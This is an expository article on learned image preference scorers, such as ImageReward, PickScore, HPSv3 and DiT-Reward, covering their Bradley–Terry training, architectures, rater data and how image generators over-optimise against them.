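# Image preference scorers as stand-ins for human judgement: why they fail, and whether some architectures fail less

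## What an image preference scorer is and what it replaces

An image preference scorer is a model that gives a generated image a number meant to reflect how much people would like it, usually taking into account the prompt, the text used to generate the image. Researchers train these models on records of people choosing between images. They then use the scores instead of asking people again when they rank image generators, filter training data, pick the best of several images, or steer a generator's training. Papers also call these scorers reward models or human preference models. The main reason for using one is to save labour. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, called human evaluation the touchstone but thought it too labour-intensive to scale, and hoped for "a virtual evaluator free from dependence on humans".

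The score is therefore a proxy for human judgement. How good a proxy it is depends a lot on where the choices came from and how people use the score.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where a visitor types a prompt, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist", and gets two images. The visitor clicks the better one or declares a tie. The site then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again, until the visitor changes the prompt. The site records each choice as the prompt, the two images, and a label: [1, 0] if the visitor chose the left image, [0, 1] if they chose the right, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. Kirstain and colleagues trained their scorer, PickScore, on 583,747 of these records from 4,375 users, an average of about 130 per user.

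### From choices to a score

Nobody on that website gives an image a mark out of ten. To get from choices to a number for each image, one needs an assumption about how the two are related, and nearly everyone in this field takes it from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons. Write $s(x, A)$ for the score of image A under prompt $x$. The model assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

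$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,A) - s(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores imply that people choose each image half the time. A gap of 0.2 implies that they choose the higher-scoring image about 55% of the time, a gap of 1 implies 73%, and a gap of 3 implies 95%.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the person chose image $y_w$ over image $y_l$, the loss is

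$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the network scores A one point higher than B. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, if the person chose A, and 1.31 if they chose B. Each training step adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

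If 100 people judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. The gap therefore measures how consistently people pick one image over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. The ideal gap is enormous if everyone finds A very slightly nicer, and zero if half the people love A and the other half love B.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine where zero lies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with unlimited comparisons, scores converge to the true values only up to an additive constant. Because people compare images made from the same prompt, that constant can differ from one prompt to the next. If a portrait scores 9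 and a teapot scores 7, those scores don't establish which image is better.

The scales of different scorers have nothing in common either. Among the six generators that Xu and colleagues compared, the best had an average ImageReward score of 0.26. The later scorer HPSv3 gave its best generator, Kolors, an average of 10.55. Comparing two generators' averages on one scorer is still legitimate if both worked from the same prompts, because the unknown constants cancel. But the gaps can be less impressive than the ranking suggests. HPSv3's runner-up, Flux-dev, had 10.43, and a gap of 0.12 put through the formula above comes to something like 53 wins in 100. (Only something like: HPSv3 uses a modified version of the formula, and a win rate computed from an average gap is not quite the average win rate.)

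### The scorers in circulation

Five scorers come up often. Besides ImageReward and PickScore, they are HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*), MPS (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*) and HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *HPSv3*). In the table, "backbone" means the pretrained network on which the researchers built the scorer. CLIP and BLIP are networks that relate images to text, and Qwen2-VL is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input.

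| Scorer | Year | Paper | Backbone | Human choices in the dataset | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | Xu and colleagues | BLIP | 136,892 | DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated images |
| PickScore | 2023 | Kirstain and colleagues | CLIP-H | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | Wu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 | Nine generators (four in the training part) and COCO photographs |
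| MPS | 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | CLIP with an added cross-attention layer | 918,315 pairs, each judged on four questions | Nine generators (six in the training part) |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | 16 generators and photographs |

The first four were trained on images from generators that are now several years out of date, but they are still in use. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026) uses PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 as metrics. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) audits all five, using version 2.1 of HPSv2. The datasets have also kept growing. The company Arena, which runs a public site where visitors vote between images from unnamed generators, has trained a scorer on about 5 million votes.

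### Where the proxy can fail

Several steps separate human judgement from the score, and something can go wrong at each one. People judge some images to be good, and they make choices under particular instructions. Someone turns those choices into labels, and a network fits the labels. The fitted network then computes a score for an image that no person has rated.

Which image people prefer depends on the question they are asked. Zhang and colleagues had annotators compare images on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt, and overall. In one pair they show, the prettier image gets the prompt wrong. A scorer trained on overall choices learns whatever trade-off its raters made between such qualities. Arena voters seem to favour looks over fidelity to the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked eleven generators against long lists of details requested in the prompts.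 The fourth most faithful of the eleven, recraft-v4, ranked only 29th in the public vote.

Turning choices into labels discards information. MPS's annotators rated each image from 1 to 5, but the label records only which image rated higher, so a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 4 against a 3. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on those annotated pairs where confidence in the annotators' verdict exceeded 95%, which excludes most of the pairs people disagree about.

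A more worrying example is *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends HPSv3 to newer generators. Its filter used HPSv3 and a VLM judge, which is a general VLM that researchers prompt to rate or compare images without training it on preference data for the task. When both disagreed with the human annotator, the filter discarded the human label. The paper calls this criterion conservative, but it cut roughly 309,000 labelled pairs to 212,000. Some of the discarded labels must have been careless mistakes. Others may have been cases where people's preferences had diverged from HPSv3's scores, which the new scorer needed to learn.

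Then there is the fitting. A network trained on half a million clicks will pick up any regularity that predicts clicks in that collection, whether or not it has to do with quality. The collections are lopsided, too. Wu and colleagues calculated that 34.9% of the records in Pick-a-Pic belong to prompts that recur more than 50 times, and that these make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. (Kirstain and colleagues knew about the problem and gave frequent prompts less weight in training.)

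Lastly, people apply the finished scorer to out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those in its training data. Real photographs are out-of-distribution for ImageReward, PickScore and MPS, whose training data contained only generated images. The training data for HPSv2 and HPSv3 included some photographs. Images from any generator released after the data collection ended are also out-of-distribution.

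The usual test of a scorer is its pairwise accuracy, the share of image pairs in which it gives the higher score to the image people chose. This test can detect a poor fit to the labels, and poor performance on new images if the test set contains some. But it counts the labels as correct, so it can't detect a badly chosen question or a filter that removed awkward answers.

### Four uses and how hard each leans on the score

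The least demanding use of a scorer is comparing generators. Someone runs several generators on the same prompts, averages each one's scores and ranks the generators by their averages. If nobody has tuned the generators to score well, their images are not especially likely to trigger the scorer's errors, and random errors average out. Systematic errors remain, so a scorer that overrates saturated colour, for example, gives higher scores to generators that produce more of it. Arena uses a scorer this way to rank a new generator in under an hour, before enough human votes have come in.

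Rankings of this kind often come as Elo ratings. An Elo rating summarises many pairwise votes in one number per generator, and the gap between two ratings implies a win rate. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated generator. This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so a score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) computed from 5.39 million human votes in June, the top model had 1385 points and the second 1273, which implies that the top model would win about 66 of 100 comparisons between them. *GenArena* computes its Elo ratings from the verdicts of a VLM judge instead of human votes.

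Filtering data relies somewhat more on the score, because the score decides which images are kept. Ma and colleagues collected good photographs for HPSv3's dataset by keeping the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic predictor, which is similar to a preference scorer but learns from ratings of single images. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) uses ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and other scorers to score candidate images and build training pairs for a model that fills in missing parts of pictures. Images with undeservedly high scores are over-represented among those that pass such a filter, and the next model learns from them.

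Best-of-n means generating n images for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues tried it with 64 images, Kirstain and colleagues with 100, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) with 50. The winning image can score so high because it is very good or because the scorer is very wrong about it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a simple case in which the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. The share of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is then the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half the lead comes from error. Quality still rises with the score in this case, but more slowly.

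The heaviest use of a scorer is to optimise images or the generator itself for its score. Guidance and related gradient methods follow the scorer's gradient, the direction of change that would raise the score fastest. The method that Xu and colleagues proposed alongside ImageReward uses this gradient to update the generator's weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning does not need a gradient from the scorer. The generator produces batches of images, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Large developers now do this routinely. For example, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen's image generator against VLM-based scorers for prompt alignment, aesthetics and portraits.

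The Kullback–Leibler divergence roughly quantifies this ordering by measuring how far selection or training has moved the images from what the generator produces by itself. Comparison alone gives a divergence of zero, and keeping the top tenth gives $\ln 10$, about 2.3. Best-of-n gives $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for 100 images and only about 10 for 60,000. Nothing similar slows the growth of the divergence in RL fine-tuning, because every step starts from the already altered model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also warn that it is a poor measure for comparing RL with best-of-n, since RL diverged far more for the same improvement. A stronger reason for ranking RL last is that it can move the generator to images it would practically never have made, whereas best-of-n can only choose among images that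 the original generator already makes with some regularity.

Reward hacking becomes a serious worry here. The term means that the score rises while the images get no better, or get worse, by human judgement. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became garishly over-saturated at around step 160.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers that call a scorer robust may mean that it stays accurate on new kinds of image, such as the output of later generators, or that it is hard to exploit when someone maximises the score. *HPSv3++* treats these as separate axes, the capability of the generator and the number of RL steps it has gone through, and argues that HPSv3 has trouble on both.

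A scorer's accuracy on unfamiliar images and its resistance to exploitation are different properties, though they overlap because a generator deep into RL also makes images unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Accuracy is an average over a collected set of images, whereas optimisation searches for images that the scorer overrates. If one image in a thousand is overrated, the effect on accuracy is tiny, but the generator may end up producing little else after RL. Conversely, a scorer that gave every image the same score would be impossible to exploit, but it would also be useless.

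So evidence for one kind of robustness should not count as evidence for the other, as Arena's own scorer illustrates. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, 2026) trained it on votes about more than 100 generators, collected up to June 2026, about as broad and recent as such data get. When they fine-tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on that score alone, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. The same thing happened with PickScore.

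## How the main designs compute a score

Nearly all preference scorers are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or a close variant. The designs differ in how much of the image survives resizing, at what point the model combines the prompt with the image, and what the backbone had learned before preference training. Each group of researchers argues that its choices should make a scorer more accurate or harder to exploit. Most of these arguments are plausible, but some conflict, so they are best read as hypotheses.

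### CLIP-type encoders: two vectors and one multiplication

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP-H, a large CLIP-type encoder. It contains two transformers, which are networks whose layers let the pieces of an input exchange information. One transformer processes the image and the other processes the text, and the two don't interact until the last step.

Wu and colleagues list the sizes for HPSv2. The image encoder takes a picture of 224×224 pixels, so anything larger has to shrink first. It cuts the picture into 256 square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Out comes a single vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole image. The text encoder takes up to 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its 24 layers also end in one vector of 1,024 numbers. The score of image $y$ under prompt $x$, as Kirstain and colleagues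 write it for PickScore, is

$$s(x,y) = T \; E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y).$$

Both vectors have length 1, so their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. $T$ is a multiplier that CLIP learns along with its other weights.

HPSv2 scores are cosines multiplied by 100, and without that multiplier the Bradley–Terry formula would barely separate the generators. On Wu and colleagues' animation prompts, the worst generator averaged 23.34 and the best 28.24, or cosines of about 0.23 and 0.28. Given that gap of 0.05, the formula implies that the better generator wins 51% of the time, compared with about 99% when the gap is multiplied by 100.

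Both papers describe their loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice and the predicted probabilities. When the person chooses one image, this is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss, $\log(1+e^{s_l-s_w})$, where $s_w$ is the score of the chosen image and $s_l$ that of the other. Ma and colleagues work through the algebra in the supplement to HPSv3, though with a sign misprinted. PickScore's version also covers ties, which are labelled [0.5, 0.5]. For a tie, the loss is zero if the scores are equal and 0.12 if they differ by 1, so training on ties pulls the two scores together.

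Both scorers were trained for only 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, less than one pass over their respective datasets, and PickScore's training took under an hour on eight GPUs. Wu and colleagues left the first 12 layers of the image encoder and the first 13 of the text encoder unchanged. Much of what these scorers compute therefore still comes from CLIP, which was trained to match captions to images in a large, messy collection from the web.

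Wu and colleagues build on CLIP because they regard predicting preferences as a kind of image classification, which CLIP's pretraining already makes it good at. Kirstain and colleagues say less about architecture and emphasize their data, which records the choices of people who actually wanted the images.

A cosine between prompt and image vectors can reward qualities people like regardless of the prompt, as well as how well the image matches it. If the text vectors of different prompts have some direction in common, an image vector that leans in that direction scores higher whatever the prompt, and fine-tuning can make the vectors of attractive images lean that way. Something like this may well have happened. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picks more attractive images than the original CLIP-H does, sometimes even when they follow the prompt less faithfully. In Wu and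 colleagues' experiments, freezing the whole image encoder reduced accuracy a good deal more than freezing the whole text encoder, which barely reduced it.

A lot of information is lost in producing the two vectors. Shrinking a 1024×1024 image to 224×224 leaves about 1/21 of the pixels, and each patch covers a 64×64 square of the original. A distant face, a few fingers or a line of small lettering can fit inside one patch, and raters may well notice such details. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how resolution affects people's preferences, and expect it to matter more as generated images get larger. Anything in the prompt after the 77th token has no effect on the score.

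The text encoder receives the words in order, but that order can be lost when the encoder compresses them into one vector, because CLIP's pretraining does little to preserve it. To match a caption to a photograph of a dog chasing a cat, it is normally enough to detect a dog and a cat, because the competing captions describe something else. Similarly, if the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere, no step in the calculation compares the word "red" with the part of the image that contains the cube. And since the score is a sum of 1,024 products, high values in some can offset low values in others, which makes it easier to raise the score without fixing the image.

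### Cross-attention: comparing words with patches

BLIP, the backbone of ImageReward, brings text and image together earlier. Its image encoder also turns patches into vectors, but it hands all of them on instead of only a summary. In the text encoder, as *BLIP* (2022) describes it, every layer has an extra operation called cross-attention between its two usual ones. For each word $i$ the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each patch $j$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The word then receives a weighted average of the patches' values:

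$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the query for "cube" fits the keys of the patches that show the cube, most of the weight goes to those patches, and the vector for "cube" now contains information about what is there. The next layer can combine it with the vector for "red".

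ImageReward repeats this through 12 layers. BLIP adds a special marker to the text, and the marker's final vector represents the prompt and image together. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, turns that vector into one number. ImageReward then subtracts 0.167 and divides by 1.033, presumably so that an average image scores around zero.

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on rankings of four to nine images per prompt. They split each ranking into pairs, so nine images with no ties give 36 pairs. The network quickly began to overfit, memorising its training pairs instead of learning patterns that apply to new images. Keeping 70% of the transformer layers fixed helped.

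ImageReward uses BLIP because it beat CLIP in preliminary tests. The paper suggests two reasons for this: BLIP processes text and image jointly through cross-attention, and it was trained on bootstrapped data, for which its developers cleaned up and supplemented captions from the web. The experiment did not separate the two, so it doesn't show how much cross-attention contributes by itself.

In principle, this design can capture word order and local structure much better than two separate vectors can. ImageReward loses some of this advantage because it also shrinks images to 224×224 and cuts prompts off after 35 tokens, less than half of CLIP's limit. A detailed 80-word prompt therefore loses most of its details before the model compares the text with the image. MPS falls between the two designs, with a single cross-attention layer on top of CLIP.

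### A vision-language model with a number at the end

A VLM takes the merging further by putting the image's patches and the prompt's words into one sequence and passing information along it at each layer. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 this way from Qwen2-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They argue that CLIP and BLIP features are either too broad in meaning or too few to capture what people respond to, and that a VLM's features are richer. They also resize images to 448×448 instead of 224×224, which keeps four times as many pixels but still only about a fifth of those in a 1024×1024 image.

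A VLM normally outputs words. To get a score, Ma and colleagues attach a regression head, a small network that converts the VLM's internal features into numbers. Theirs outputs two for each image, a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\delta$ that expresses the score's uncertainty. They include $\delta$ because human labels are sometimes wrong or arbitrary, and an ordinary scorer fits them all as if they were equally reliable.

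The uncertainty enters through the loss. HPSv3 treats the score of each image as a draw from a normal distribution, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores that the two images might have:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \iint \sigma(r_A - r_B)\; \mathcal{N}(r_A;\, \mu_A, \delta_A^2)\; \mathcal{N}(r_B;\, \mu_B, \delta_B^2)\; dr_A\, dr_B.$$

The integral has no simple solution, but a standard approximation shows what it does:

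$$P(A \succ B \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,(\delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2)}}\right).$$

Greater uncertainty moves the predicted probability closer to a half. Suppose A's mean is 3 points above B's. With no uncertainty, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 95%. With a standard deviation of 2 for each image, it is about 82%. If the person chose B, the loss is 3.0 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Training can therefore reduce the loss from a surprising label by raising $\delta$ instead of moving the means closer together. But raising $\delta$ for every image increases the loss on clear cases, because their probabilities end up too close to a half.

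It is less clear how much uncertainty the training data contained. Ma and colleagues had already filtered their own annotations for near-unanimous pairs. But about 620,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's dataset and choices by Midjourney users, and at least Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney record what one user happened to pick. The loss probably matters most for pairs from those two sources. The meaning of $\delta$ is also somewhat ambiguous. As the approximation shows, a large gap with large uncertainty gives much the same probability as a small gap with small uncertainty, so one shouldn't take $\delta$ as a direct measure of how much people disagree about an image.

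When people use HPSv3 to rank images, they take $\mu$ as the score and ignore $\delta$. An image far outside the training data might have a large $\delta$, which would be a useful warning, but a large $\delta$ doesn't lower the image's rank. Ma and colleagues also mention that no single-number score shows whether an image lost points for its colours, style or sharpness.

Ban and colleagues' Arena scorer is much larger and has a simpler output. It uses Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and adds a special token at the end of the sequence. Each position in this type of language model can draw only on earlier positions, so the last one is the natural place to collect information about the whole input. A linear head, which computes a weighted sum, turns the vector at that token into a score. Ban and colleagues trained the scorer in a single pass through Arena's votes, using the ordinary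 Bradley–Terry loss with no uncertainty term.

Ban and colleagues added a precaution that the papers on the earlier scorers don't describe. During training, they randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise to make the scorer less sensitive to such low-level properties. The reasoning is roughly that if voters slightly prefer vivid images, a scorer will learn to use vividness to predict votes. Randomly changing the vividness while keeping the vote the same makes vividness a weaker predictor, so the network has to rely more on other things. That should remove one of the easiest ways for a generator to raise its score.

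But people do sometimes choose an image because its contrast is better, and the random changes obscure that information too. A scorer that has learned to ignore saturation, for example, can't penalise oversaturated images. Ban and colleagues don't present the scorer as a complete measure of quality. They say it doesn't explicitly monitor whether the image follows the prompt, even though the prompt is part of its input, and they use separate checks for that.

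### Generative scorers: the probability of "yes"

A regression head replaces the part of a VLM that produces words. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a head that outputs a number is a "paradigm mismatch" with a model that learned to predict the next token, and that it stops the scorer from making full use of that pretraining. In the paper's alternative, the VLM receives the prompt, two images and an instruction that lists what to consider, such as whether the objects and the text in the image are correct. The VLM must then answer whether image 2 is better than image 1, and the score is the probability that its next word is "yes".

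Here is how that probability comes about. At each position a language model computes a vector $h$ and then a number $z_v = w_v \cdot h$ for every word $v$ in its vocabulary, where $w_v$ is a fixed list of weights for that word. The probability of "yes" is $e^{z_{\text{yes}}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over all words. After training on yes-or-no answers, practically all of the probability falls on two words, and then

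$$P(\text{yes}) \approx \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}) = \sigma\big((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h\big).$$

This is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. It is therefore a linear head like the Arena scorer's, except that its weights start from what the model already associates with "yes" and "no" instead of from scratch. That may well be a better start, especially with little training data. But after hundreds of thousands of training pairs, the starting weights of one small layer might not matter much, so the mismatch seems less fundamental than the argument implies.

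Other differences may matter more, such as whether the scorer sees one image or two at a time. A direct comparison can pick up small differences that two separate scores might miss. Wu, Gao and colleagues use such comparisons to fine-tune a generator. The generator first produces several candidates for each prompt, and the scorer compares them in pairs to find the best. That image becomes the reference, and later images are rewarded according to the probability that they beat it.

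Comparing images in pairs also has drawbacks. Finding the best of 16 candidates can take up to 120 comparisons. The verdicts can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which is impossible with one score per image. The order of the images can also affect the verdict, so Ban and colleagues asked in both orders whenever they had a general VLM compare two images.

A generative scorer's probability also can't exceed 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a probability of one half to about 0.01 at 99%. Once a new image clearly beats the reference, making it more extreme therefore gains almost nothing. This might make a generative scorer harder to exploit, but a trick that reliably produces a confident "yes" still earns nearly the full reward. The limit also makes the score less informative about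 good images, because an image that is a little better than a mediocre reference and one that is far better can both score near 1.

The training data also contains reasons written by a larger VLM. In one example, the prompt asks for an inflatable fruit-shaped cap. The answer is "no", because image 2 shows an inflatable watermelon that covers the face, whereas image 1 shows something one could wear as a cap. Some training examples give the reasons first and others give the verdict first. Wu, Gao and colleagues use the verdict-first format when fine-tuning a generator because it is faster. The model then produces the score before it writes any reasons, so the reasoning can only help through what the network learned in training.

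The scorer also has a pointwise form, which predicts "yes" or "no" to whether a single image meets a standard of quality. This form needs less compute, and Wu, Gao and colleagues use it to choose between unfinished images during generation. They train it with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a small extra term that rewards "yes" for the image people chose and "no" for the one they rejected. They say the extra term helps the training converge. This may be because of a limit on the Bradley–Terry loss. If its scores are the probabilities of "yes", as the paper's definitions imply, two scores can differ by at most 1, so the loss can't fall below 0.31, however obvious the choice.

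The extra term also determines where zero lies, which the Bradley–Terry loss can't do. A pointwise "yes" is meant to be an absolute judgement, but the training labels are still relative. The losing image in a pair is labelled "no" even if both are excellent, and the winning image is labelled "yes" even if both are terrible.

### Scorers built from the image generator

All the backbones described so far learned from existing images and text, and they usually describe or match pictures. Two designs from 2026 use the image generator itself as the backbone.

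Generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 work on compressed versions of images, called latents, rather than directly on pixels. A separate network compresses each image into a latent, which is a smaller grid of numbers, and another can turn the latent back into an image. During training, the developers add random noise to latents and the generator learns to remove it, using the prompt as a guide. To produce a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

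Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, argue that a network which can do this must already contain information about visual quality, composition and the match between image and prompt. They take the 8-billion-parameter generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and feed it a finished image. Since the generator has learned from noisy latents, a perfectly clean one would be an unfamiliar input, so they add a trace of noise:

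$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\, z_0 + \tau\,\epsilon, \qquad \tau = 0.005,$$

where $z_0$ is the image's latent and $\epsilon$ is random noise. With so little noise, the score still refers to the original image.

The latent and the prompt then go through the generator's 38 layers together. DiT-Reward averages the vectors for all image positions at each of layers 15, 23, 28 and 37 (counting from 0), which gives one vector per layer. It joins the four vectors end to end, and an MLP turns the result into a score. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss and the same data mixture as HPSv3, which helps to separate the effect of the backbone from the effect of the data.

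The second part of Yang and colleagues' argument is about using the scorer to fine-tune a generator. Developers of language models often start the model they are training and the model that scores it from the same pretrained network, so that both represent things in a similar way. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to images. If the scorer and generator use the same latents, this also saves time, because each result doesn't have to be converted to pixels and encoded again.

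But a scorer built from the generator may miss the generator's mistakes. If the generator has learned a distorted representation of how hands hold a cup, the scorer starts with the same distortion, and only the human preference data can correct it. A scorer that works directly on latents also can't detect errors introduced when they are converted to pixels, although people would see them.

DiT-Reward loses local structure when it averages the image vectors across positions. If a mangled hand covers 1% of the positions, those positions make up 1% of the average. The hand's effect on the score may be larger, because earlier layers can spread information about it to other positions, but the averaging gives it no extra weight. The final step also leaves out the vectors for the prompt's words, so the prompt influences the score only through its effect on the image vectors. Yang and colleagues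 suggest adding the word vectors in future work to make the score more sensitive to the prompt.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do include them in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. Their scorer, DiNa-LRM, is a diffusion-native latent reward model built on the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It replaces plain averaging with learned query vectors that draw on the image and the prompt through cross-attention, so a query can in principle concentrate on one region. It also keeps more of the image, because over 80% of the training images stay at their original resolution and shape, whereas HPSv3 resizes every image to about the same modest size.

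Its treatment of noise is more ambitious than DiT-Reward's. Liu and colleagues train on latents with anything from no noise to nothing but noise, and adjust the loss to match. They replace the Bradley–Terry model with Thurstone's, an older relative in which each image's perceived quality is its score plus a normally distributed error. The chance of preferring A is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2\,(k\,t^2 + \sigma_u^2)}}\right),$$

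where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t$ is the noise level from 0 to 1, and Liu and colleagues set $k = 2$ and $\sigma_u = 0.1$. A score gap of 0.2 implies a 92% preference if the images are clean, but only 58% if they are half noise. This makes sense, because nobody can judge an image well through heavy noise, and it stops training from demanding confident verdicts on such images.

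The loss for a pair is $1-\sqrt{p}$, where $p is the probability the model gives to the image people chose. This loss never exceeds 1, while the usual loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the scores also shrinks toward zero as $p$ does, so careless labels do less harm. But correct labels to which the model gives a very low probability also have less influence, and those may be the ones it most needs to learn from.

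DiNa-LRM can score a finished image using a single low noise level or several levels at once. With several, it passes the features from all of them to the same head, which produces one score. Heavier noise hides fine detail but leaves the broad composition, so the levels may provide different evidence. Liu and colleagues expect that using several levels makes scores more stable but takes more computation.

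They also see an advantage over VLMs in that the generator can follow the scorer's gradient without going through pixels. This is an argument about efficiency, and the same property could well make the scorer easier to exploit, since the gradient is as useful for finding the scorer's errors as for finding better images.

### Written criteria with learned weights

The last design responds to a complaint about all single-number scorers. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, argue that squeezing many qualities into one opaque score allows a generator to gain points with bright lighting or sharp detail while it ignores the prompt, and leaves nobody able to see why. They therefore write the criteria out. For each criterion $r_j$, a VLM judge looks at the image and the prompt, and the probability of its answering "yes" becomes the criterion's score. The total is a weighted sum:

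$$s(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P(\text{yes} \mid r_j, x, y).$$

Without training the VLM, the method learns from people's choices which criteria to include and how much each should count. By default, it uses only 256 pairs of images.

It starts by showing a VLM each pair along with the human choice. The VLM explains the choice and extracts general rules from its explanation. The judge then scores both images in every pair on every rule. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the difference between images A and B on rule $j$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the person chose A and $-1$ if they chose B. The weights come from minimising

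$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_{i} \log \sigma\Big(c_i \sum_j w_j\, \Delta_{ij}\Big).$$

The paper prints this without the minus sign, which taken literally would favour weights that contradict the human choices. The first part penalises weights in proportion to their size, which pushes the weights of redundant or unhelpful rules to exactly zero. The second part is the Bradley–Terry loss again. The method keeps the rules with the largest positive weights and looks for pairs that they still rank wrongly. The VLM then diagnoses what the rules missed and proposes new ones, and the cycle repeats. If a pair has come up more than four times, the method drops it as probably noisy or unlearnable.

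The result is easier to inspect than a vector of 1,024 numbers, because anyone can see when an image scores well for lighting and badly for missing objects. But once the criteria are added up, the generator is still optimised for a single number, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Suppose that "all requested objects are present" has weight 3 and "the lighting is attractive" has weight 2. An image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95 gets 3.4 points, while one with 0.8 and 0.4 gets 3.2. The first image scores higher even though it is more likely to lack something the user asked for.

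Each criterion is also useful only if the judge can check it. A question about the number of fingers doesn't help if the VLM can't count them, and the VLM's working resolution limits every answer. Kao and colleagues choose the 256 pairs by using an existing reward model to find ones with a clear winner, so the criteria initially come from cases where an older scorer already gave the two images very different scores. The same list applies to every prompt, which makes it compact and reusable but leaves out anything people like about particular images that the criteria don't cover.

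## Studies of the people whose choices are the training data

The choices that preference scorers learn from are answers to a question, and the large datasets put quite different questions to their raters.

### The questions raters answer

Pick-a-Pic has the shortest instruction, which *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* quotes as "Click the image you personally prefer." Its users judge images made from their own prompts, so unlike paid raters, they had a picture in mind. Kirstain and colleagues piloted three formats and kept the one with two images and the option of a tie because it did best on both user engagement and rater agreement.

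Paid raters ranked the images in HPDv2, the second version of the Human Preference Dataset, which was used to train HPSv2. In their guide for the raters, Wu and colleagues ask them to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to consider both image quality and the match with the prompt. Raters should place an attractive image above a badly distorted or blurry one, even if the attractive one follows the prompt less well. They should use the match with the prompt to decide only when the images look about equally good. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guide places a clean image in which the cat has elf ears instead of horns above one with repeated parts and blurring.

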